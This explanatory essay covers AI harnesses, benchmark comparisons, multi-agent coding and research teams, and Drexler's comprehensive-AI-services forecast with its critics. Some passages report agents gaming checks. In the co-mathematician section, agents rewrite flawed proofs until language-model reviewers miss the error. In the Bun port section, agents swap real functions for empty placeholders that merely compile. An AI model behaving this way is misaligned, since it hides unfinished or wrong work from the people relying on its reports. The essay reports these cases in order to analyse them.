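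| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 |

All four did better with tools, and Deep Think's lead over Claude almost disappeared. However, the figures come from a company's product page rather than a controlled experiment, and the competitors may have used different harnesses. The figures also don't separate the effect of search from that of running code. Many of the exam's questions are public, so a search could find answers as well as useful background.

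Extra tools made no measurable difference in a smaller comparison from 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 unpublished mathematics problems on OpenAI's website, where it could search the web and run code. It also solved six in Epoch's usual harness, which offered Python but no search. The two sets of six were not identical, so chance probably affected both results.

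### How much the harness matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves, and the score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses.

The Standard harness gives models from every company the same simple interface and lets them write notes and carry them forward from move to move. The Provider Adapter harness instead uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter version.

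The best-known scores are 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. They come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings, shown here with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
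|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

When both use the same reasoning setting, the adapter's lead over the Standard harness ranges from 36 points at "max" to about 80 at "low". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. The adapter also cost less at every setting.

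OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same test. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had access to a record of recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output.

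Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the gap must come from the harnesses. The adapter added memory but no knowledge of the games. Memory alone is not enough, however, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with similar help, although on a different set of games. Both comparisons also changed two settings at once, so they can't show how much each setting contributed.

Not every model would gain as much from such an adapter. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and a model trained to rely on written notes might lose less in the Standard harness. Astra and its memory system are fitted to each other, unlike a model and a calendar server. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent is misleading because it changes both the model and the harness. TNW acknowledges that it published the comparison without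 that warning.

ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard harness gives a more even comparison between companies. The adapter is the fairer test of whether Astra can learn the games, because the people who set the human baseline could remember why they made their earlier moves.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra built and used its own specialised components. It first wrote a maze solver, then added one program for combat, another for moving patrols and a third that compared its predictions with what happened. Extra machinery doesn't always help, however. In a 2026 competition on the same games, one of the winning entries scored best with all of its extra machinery switched off, ARC Prize reports.

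### Do better models absorb the gains?

Next year's model may do as well on its own as a system built around today's models. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test from ARC Prize, offers some evidence of this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has two guesses to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

On 3 February 2026 ARC Prize announced that a system by the independent researcher Johan Land led the ARC-AGI-2 test with a score of 72.9 per cent. Land (2026) explains in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* that the system makes up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle. In eight attempts the model receives the grids as text, in ten it receives a picture, and in 11 it writes a program to transform the grid. GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the attempts, Gemini 3 makes seven and Claude Opus 4.5 makes one.

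Three more runs of GPT-5.2 then judge the attempts. Each is given all the attempts together, including the reasoning, and picks a first and second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. The two grids with the most points become the system's guesses.

Land analysed a run on 167 public test grids. The system solved 128, and at least one attempt was correct for 144. The judges solved seven more grids than a simple majority vote would have. On one of these, 12 attempts gave the same wrong answer and eight gave another, but the judges picked the only correct attempt. The different formats also helped. Among the 130 grids that received all 29 attempts, 15 had correct answers from only one format: two from text, six from pictures and seven from programs.

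In the official test, GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9 per cent at $1.90 per puzzle, while Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle. Each additional puzzle it solved therefore cost about $185. Repeated failures of OpenAI's service probably inflated the cost, since Land's own run on the public puzzles cost about half as much.

Land's two closest rivals both scored about 54 per cent. One was GPT-5.2 Pro, and his table lists the other as a system that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro. Land describes both as standalone models, but Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31.1 per cent.

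On 12 February Google reported 84.6 per cent for an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, which it now lists as Gemini 3.1 Deep Think. Deep Think may also combine many attempts, so this result doesn't show that a single model had overtaken an assembled system. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributed the previous version's performance to "advanced parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses at once. Google has said less about how the February version works.

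The ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better test. It scored 77.1 per cent at $0.96 per puzzle, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. That is slightly better than Land's system at about a fortieth of the cost. A newer model had absorbed the older system's score, but this doesn't mean that assembling a system around the newer model would be useless:

| Main model | Score alone | Larger system | System's score | Share of failures removed |
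|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | Deep Think, December 2025 | 45.1% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | Poetiq | 54.0% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | Land | 72.9% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | Deep Think, February 2026 | 84.6% | 33% |

The gain from Deep Think fell from 14 points to 7.5 as the underlying model improved, which fits Land's prediction that such gaps will narrow. But the newer model left fewer puzzles unsolved, and Deep Think solved a larger share of those than before. The table is only a rough guide, because Land also used two other models and the two versions of Deep Think may work differently. It suggests that an assembled system soon loses its lead unless its developer keeps replacing the model inside it.

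### Google's AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, the system that used the SAT solver, is a harness around Gemini models for research projects. It has tools for searching the literature, writing and testing programs, and running large calculations on many machines. Several agents divide the work and keep their results, including failed attempts, in shared files.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of questions about groups, the mathematical structures used to study symmetry. One part of the system wrote a proof and another found a gap in it. Lackenby saw a clever strategy in the flawed proof and realised he knew how to fill the gap. He explained how, and the system wrote a complete proof.

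The co-mathematician writes informal proofs, so some errors that Lean could catch can get past its reviewers, which are language models. An agent that can't repair an argument sometimes rewrites it until the reviewers no longer detect the error. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare. They suggest adding AlphaProof, a Google system that writes formal proofs, for problems that existing formal libraries can express.

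In May 2026 Zheng and colleagues reported that the co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 private problems (48 per cent) in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19 per cent in Epoch's harness. Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the system's parallel investigations, reviews and tools. But the system could also work on a problem for up to 48 hours with no limit on tokens, while the harness capped the base model. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra parts and how much from extra computation.

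In June, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 41 private ones. abvx's blog post *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* reports new scores of about 75.6 per cent for the co-mathematician and 72.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The co-mathematician's lead on the corrected set was about one problem. Because the problems changed, its rise from 48 to 75.6 per cent is not evidence that the system had improved.

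By September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, so its self-reported score warrants some caution. Even so, this assembled system's lead also seems to have lasted only a few months.

### Choosing a model for each request

A harness can also choose between models. A router may send simple requests to a small, cheap model and difficult ones to a large model. This router differs from the one in a mixture of experts, which chooses parts of one model for each token. A cascade instead tries the small model first and uses the large one only if the first answer fails a check.

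Suppose a request costs s on the small model and L on the large one, and the harness passes on a share e of requests. Ignoring the cost of the check, the average cost of the cascade is

s + e × L

If s is 1 cent, L is 20 cents and e is 30 per cent, the average cost is 7 cents instead of 20. The cascade saves money as long as e is below 1 − s/L, which is 95 per cent here.

The check is usually the hard part. Suppose the small model answers 80 of 100 requests correctly. The check rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 15 of the right ones, so the harness sends 30 requests to the large model. Even if the large model never makes a mistake, five wrong answers still reach users. Cascades are therefore better suited to programs, which can be tested, than to essays.

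Land's system checked its answers by comparing attempts at a puzzle, and stopped if the first eight mostly agreed. This happened for 37 of the public test grids, and 36 of those answers were correct, compared with 92 of the other 130. In the one failure, every model applied a colour key as it had worked in the examples, but its meaning was reversed. Agreement was a good sign that a puzzle was easy, but it couldn't reveal a mistake that all the models made.

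### The case for small specialised models

Agents make many model calls, and some involve little more than choosing a tool or putting data into a fixed format. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that developers waste money by sending all of these calls to one large general model. It proposes using small models instead and outlines how to move existing applications to them. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models by default, with large ones reserved for cases such as complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and combining information from very long texts.

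Errors can compound over a long task, as they can in a speech pipeline. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes about 82 per cent of tasks, and one that gets 97 per cent right completes about 54 per cent. A cheaper but less accurate model could therefore cost more per finished task, especially if a person has to sort out the failures.

Specialised models can also stand idle, as the machines for large blocks did at Portsmouth. A company that runs ten small models on its own hardware needs enough capacity for each one's busiest hour, while a large general model can serve thousands of customers whose busy hours differ. Renting small models from a provider with many customers reduces this problem, but a model trained for one company's forms may have no other users.

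As with a specialised chip, the total saving has to exceed the cost of development. If collecting examples, training and testing cost $20,000 and each call saves 1 cent, the developer needs two million calls to break even. General models may improve or become cheaper before then, and a change in the task may require new training.

A company that reads two million similar invoices a month would recover what it spent on a specialised model within a month, and it could check the totals with ordinary software. A specialised model would be much less useful for an assistant that receives a different kind of request each time, though a small general model could still handle the easy steps.

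## Teams of language-model agents

A developer can also divide a task by running one large model many times at once, with different instructions for each run. Each run is an agent, meaning a language model that works within a harness and takes many steps towards a goal. An orchestrator divides the task, gives the pieces to the agents and combines their results. It can be another language model, an ordinary program or a mixture of the two.

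### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, installs npm packages and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to decide when to free memory. Bun's programmers sometimes freed memory too early, twice or never, which caused crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

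In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust over 11 days in May 2026. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

He ran about 50 workflows, which are loops that assign pieces of work to many agents. Claude wrote and edited workflows on his instructions, and he watched their output for most of the 11 days. A program, a model and a person therefore shared the job of orchestrator.

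Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. A workflow then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a shared table. The guide and the table let agents translating different files make compatible choices without exchanging messages. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

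Within two minutes the agents were interfering with each other. They shared one copy of the code, and one ran a command that set aside all the agents' unfinished changes. Sumner banned such commands. He later sped up the work by dividing it among four copies of the code.

No part of the first complete translation worked. After the agents resolved circular dependencies, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors. A workflow divided these among 64 agents in 16 groups of four. In each group, one agent fixed errors, two checked the fixes for faults, and the fourth applied the corrections. At most 96 pairs of agents had to coordinate within these groups, compared with 2,016 pairs if every agent had needed to coordinate with every other.

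### Compiler, reviewers and tests

Each reviewer was a fresh run of the same model. It received the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code had a library close a connection later, but Rust would have freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

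Bun also had an unusually good set of tests, written in TypeScript so they could run on both the Zig and the Rust versions. They made more than a million checks on each of Linux, macOS and Windows. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

Each of these checks had gaps. When the goal was to get the code to compile, the agents began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders that compiled but didn't do the work. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

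The merged version still had 19 known regressions, or faults that the old version didn't have. In one, a line that checked a result also did some necessary work. Zig ran that line in every build, but Rust left it out of the build released to users, so the work wasn't done.

Bun's developers had fixed all 19 by July, and Anthropic was already using the Rust version in Claude Code, its coding harness. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which supports this part of Sumner's account.

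At Anthropic's list prices, the work before the merge would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. The agents produced 690 million tokens but read about 78 billion, mostly text that the system had already processed. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Neither the cost nor his estimate includes the years people had spent on Bun's design and tests.

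### One model in many roles

Sumner's port divided the work finely among 64 agents, but the agents themselves were very little specialised. Any of them could have swapped jobs with any other after a change of instructions, whereas the coaking machine at Portsmouth could never have shaped a shell. The port's most specialised components were ordinary programs, such as the compiler.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) similarly distinguishes structure scaling, which adds more agents or more varied roles, from capability scaling, which gives agents new abilities. The port was almost entirely structure scaling, and its main benefit was speed. If all 64 agents had been busy the whole time, one agent would have needed nearly two years to do the same work.

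Copies of a general model have an advantage over specialised machines because they can switch to other work when one kind runs out. When the translation was finished, the same model could fix compiler errors.

The main disadvantage of these teams is that their agents probably share blind spots. A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same bugs as the first, like a safety check in a car that relies on the same cameras as the driving system. A fresh copy that hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning may avoid some of its mistakes, but it has the same gaps in its training.

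### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team with a language model as its orchestrator. This lead agent plans the research and saves the plan, because the system cuts off input beyond 200,000 tokens. It then gives topics to several workers, which search at the same time and report back. If the findings have gaps, the lead agent can start more workers. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

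A team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. This gain is relative, so a score of 40 per cent would rise to about 76 per cent. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the search and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

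However, the team probably used much more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. The 90.2 per cent figure is good evidence that a team can use more tokens to produce better answers, but it doesn't show that a team would beat one agent given the same number of tokens.

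The lead agent's instructions also mattered a great deal. In an early run about the semiconductor shortage, one worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Early versions started as many as 50 workers for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules of thumb, such as one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research.

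In 2025 Anthropic warned that most coding tasks have fewer independent pieces than research does. Bun looks like an exception because it was an unusual kind of programming task, a translation of Zig code that already specified what almost every piece should do and how the pieces fitted together. Agents writing a new program would have to make those decisions as they went, and each decision could affect the other agents' work.

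### Teams against one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to give teams and single agents equal budgets. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and task instructions throughout. They compared one agent with four designs of team, usually with three workers:

- In an independent team, the workers never communicate, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
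- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the workers debate with each other.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers talk to each other.

The table gives average success rates for one agent and two of the designs:

| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
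| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The centralised team was much better than a single agent at financial analysis, much worse at Minecraft and no better on the other tasks. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent at office work (66 per cent) and web research (35 per cent). The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per model, so small differences there could easily be due to chance.

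Financial questions divided well into independent parts. One worker could study news about regulation, another a company's filings, and a third the effects on its operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

A single agent made a wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the item. The team assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two assignments were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages about them used up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning.

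The budgets may not have been as equal as Kim and colleagues intended. They matched the tokens for reasoning, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, but also report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, with almost the same overall success rate. This implies that the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens in total. Perhaps the messages between agents came on top of the reasoning budget. If so, the teams had an advantage, and their losses to single agents are stronger evidence than their gains.

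Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can do about 45 per cent of the tasks. The table only partly supports this, because single agents were below that level on web research and command-line tasks, and an orchestrator helped with neither. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. After a correction for having only six sets of tasks, a pattern this strong would appear about one time in ten even if the benefit of extra agents did not shrink. The result that survived the correction was only that these systems do better on tasks that single agents do well.

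The paper also reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These numbers are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. The paper puts the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

The results also depend on the model. Kim and colleagues later ran the web research tasks with three newer models. The best team design raised GPT-5.2's score only from 45 to 48 per cent, but raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 36 to 50. A formula the researchers had fitted to the earlier results selected the hybrid design for all three models, but that design was not the best for any of them.

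Larger teams were not always better either. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Eight is not necessarily the best team size, because total token use kept rising as agents were added, and tokens per agent does not measure the applications' quality.

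### Different models against copies of one

A team of different models might avoid shared blind spots. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research and compared each with a team made only of copies of the stronger model:

| Type of team | Mixed teams tested | Average difference from copies | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 7 | 12.6 points lower | 1 to 20 points lower |
| Decentralised | 6 | 2.0 points higher | 6 points lower to 6 higher |

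The small gain for decentralised teams could be due to chance. The losses in centralised teams are larger, but most of the mixtures combined a strong model with a weaker one from the same company, and replacing strong workers with weak ones should lower the score. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about teams of equally capable models with different strengths, or about models trained for different specialities.

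The only centralised team with models from two companies had Gemini 2.5 Pro as the orchestrator and GPT-5 as the workers. It solved 17 per cent of the tasks, 20 percentage points less than the team of copies. One team is too few to show whether models from different companies generally work badly together. Land's puzzle-solving system combined models from three companies successfully, but they made separate attempts at the same puzzle, so no model had to continue another's work.

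In all three families, the mixed team scored higher with the stronger model as the workers than as the orchestrator, but only by 2 to 5 points. Anthropic's research system puts the stronger model in the lead, but Anthropic doesn't report testing the reverse. The evidence for Claude is also unclear, because the paper gives two scores for its team of Claude copies, 32 and 43 per cent, and the best mixed team scored 42 per cent.

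### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of existing teams into 14 kinds. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their collection contains 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks for building teams. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each of three broad groups, based on an analysis of more than 200 runs:

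| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of the task and roles | 42% | An agent ignores part of its instructions |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent ignores what another has told it |
| Checking the result | 21% | An agent approves a wrong answer |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to another system. It explains that failures between agents also include withholding useful information and carrying on with an unclear request without asking for clarification.

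Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't prevent all of these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their comparison with human organisations, which can fail through bad structure even when their members are capable. Sumner's experience partly supports them, since he stopped the empty stand-ins by changing the reviewers' instructions without changing the model. But a better model might have understood his original request.

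The shares also don't show that one agent would have done better. A single agent can also ignore its instructions or approve its own wrong answer. Only the failures in the middle group clearly require more than one agent, and they make up little more than a third of the total.

The teams that Cemri and colleagues studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that act for different people and keep some information private. It identifies further failures that can't arise in a shared workspace, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs.

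### When to pass work on

A team is especially useful when the material is too long for one agent. Suppose ten workers each read 150,000 tokens and send back a 2,000-token summary. The orchestrator then reads 20,000 tokens instead of 1.5 million. Bun's code was probably several million tokens long, too long to fit in one agent's context, but the agents could translate most files using the shared guide and a limited amount of other code.

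Each summary also leaves things out, and a worker can't always tell what another will need. Suppose one worker learns that a company changed its name in 2019, while another finds no accounts for the company after that year. If the first leaves the name change out of its summary, the orchestrator may conclude that the company closed. A single agent that had read both sets of documents could have connected the two facts. These losses can compound over several stages, like errors in a speech pipeline.

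*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports failures in two teams. In one, whose agents worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In the other, agents criticised each other's answers and a correct minority view disappeared. Communication made this team worse because the agents treated agreement as a sign of being right.

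A reliable test can catch many of these mistakes. Bun's developers could run the tests after each change, so when a translation was bad, they usually just had to try again. A report on a company's prospects has no such test. Another agent can check its quotations and arithmetic, but will find it harder to notice that an important document is missing.

More communication does not always help a team of agents. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, coordination failures such as misunderstandings made up 1.8 per cent of errors in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, and the hybrid teams had no better overall success rate. When each step depends closely on the one before, it is usually better to give one agent all the work, along with the tokens that a team would have used for messages.

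## Drexler's forecast of AI as a set of services, and its critics

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) forecast that AI would match and then exceed people at every intellectual task through a growing collection of services, each with a limited job. He called this comprehensive AI services. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The arrangement he forecast is more varied than the 64 agents that moved Bun to Rust seven years later, which were all copies of one general model.

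Many researchers had pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single system that could do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Such a system might redesign itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Drexler agreed that AI could speed up its own development, perhaps enormously, but thought this could happen without any system redesigning itself.

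### How a collection of services could be general

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. A translation service takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. It may need to know a lot of chemistry or history to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only for translation.

No matter how many services there are, somebody will eventually want something that none of them can do, so Drexler included a service that develops new ones. It would work out what the client wants, suggest designs, train and test a new system, and monitor it in use, with other services doing much of this work. He equated general intelligence with an open-ended ability to acquire new abilities, which the collection of services could have even if no single service did.

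Drexler argues that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, and each advance can then speed up the next. One program might design chips while another looks for better training methods. In Hanson's terms, these tools aid one another in a circle.

The collection also needs a way to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggested describing tasks and services with lists of numbers, arranged so that similar tasks have similar lists. A program can compare two lists by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the three numbers stand for language, medicine and images, and a hospital wants a leaflet translated. The task's list is (0.8, 0.6, 0):

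| Service | Language | Medicine | Images | Match with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General translator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Medical translator | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 |
| X-ray reader | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

A perfect match here scores 1, so the program picks the medical translator. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers. If nothing matches well enough, the program can pass the task to a service that trains new systems, which takes longer and costs more. If that fails too, it can try a still broader service that does AI research.

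Drexler also separated learning from use. Developers can collect experience from many copies of a system, train an improved version centrally, test it and send it out, so the copies don't have to learn while in use. For example, 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day collect 10,000 hours of experience in one day, which would take a single car 1,000 days.

### What Drexler predicted and what he recommended

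Drexler meant his model both to describe how AI was developing and to prescribe how people should develop it. He predicted that AI services would outperform humans at a very wide range of tasks before anyone built a self-modifying general agent, and that such an agent would then add little value. He recommended that developers keep to limited, separately tested systems because they are safer.

The prediction and the recommendation need different evidence. If a single general system outperformed every collection of services, the prediction would be wrong, but the recommendation might matter even more. Developers who followed it would have to give up some performance for safety, which Drexler had hoped they could avoid.

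His case for safety rests partly on access to the components. Developers can limit the information that each service receives, test it alone and have rival services criticise its proposals. He also argued that a collection of services need not act like a single agent with a single goal, even if every member has consistent preferences. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
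|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores for the plans could reproduce these votes, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

This example shows only that a collection can lack a single goal. The members of a company also disagree, yet the company may pursue profit for decades. Drexler himself warned that linked services might start to behave like an agent, and that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents. He also said that somebody would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it, so the arrival of AGI alone wouldn't refute him.

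### Engelbart's team and the thousands of small insights

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 about a related question, whether a small group or a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously, while Hanson doubted it and illustrated his doubts with an imaginary company called UberTool.

UberTool picks a set of tools that aid one another and uses each improvement to make the next. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

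The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had many years' head start with the most powerful invention of his century, and his team used its own tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

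Hanson observed that Engelbart's tools didn't seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. The history of machine tools fits this well, since Brown and Sharpe took ideas from gunmakers, customers and its own sewing-machine department. Engelbart's team is weaker evidence by itself, because it might have achieved more with steady funding.

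Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", by which he meant the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work or changes its structure. He thought that recursivity, together with advantages that build on one another, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. A mouse helps a programmer edit faster, but it doesn't improve the brain that designs the next mouse. An AI that improved its own reasoning could use the better reasoning to look for further improvements.

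Suppose a first round of new tools adds 20 percentage points to a team's productivity, and each gain makes possible another r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains are 20, 10, 5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 40 points. If r is above 1, every gain is larger than the last. Engelbart's experience suggests that r was well below 1 for a small team with the computers of the 1960s, but it is weak evidence about r for an AI that can do the research itself.

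Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs would accumulate more of an advantage than human teams with tools.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding contrasts two models that help explain this disagreement. In one, individual cognitive ability is the main bottleneck to progress, so an AI with much more of it could speed up almost everything. In the other, which he favours, progress has many bottlenecks, and greater cognitive ability removes only some of them.

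If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast:

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speed if that share is 10 times as fast | Overall speed if it is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |

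Engelbart's tools may have belonged near the top of this table. Yudkowsky's argument requires AI to be near the bottom, but an AI that designed chips in seconds would still have to wait for a factory to make them. Such bottlenecks are only indirect evidence for Drexler's forecast, because they can slow a single general system as well as a collection of services.

### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation

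In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) compared his argument with Drexler's. Hanson's argument was about the lumpiness of innovation. If most progress comes from a few huge discoveries, the team that makes one may get far ahead of its rivals. If it comes from many small ones, rivals can usually keep up. Drexler's argument was about the lumpiness of tasks, or how much work has to stay together in one system to be done efficiently.

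AI could be lumpy in one way and smooth in the other:

| | Progress comes in many small steps | Progress comes in a few large steps |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate services do the work | Many suppliers improve their own services | One supplier may suddenly improve a whole range of services |
| One broad system does the work | Several companies have similar general systems | One general system may leap far ahead |

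A general language model that several companies improve at about the same pace would belong in the lower left. In that case, Hanson would be right about innovation and Drexler would be wrong about tasks.

### Would one system work better?

Hanson quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who agreed with part of the forecast. Shah expected services to come before AGI because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computation. But he thought a single AGI agent would outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one. End-to-end training had already beaten structured approaches in vision and language, a pattern like Sutton's bitter lesson.

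Drexler accepted end-to-end training within a component but objected to training one undifferentiated system for everything. For instance, a car that learns only from roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, but a component that models human behaviour can learn about this from playgrounds. He thought it implausible that joint training on rewards would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving.

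Shah also questioned whether learning and use would stay separate. He pointed out that a trained system with an external memory might plan while in use, without further training.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the most detailed objections to Drexler's forecast in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought that powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

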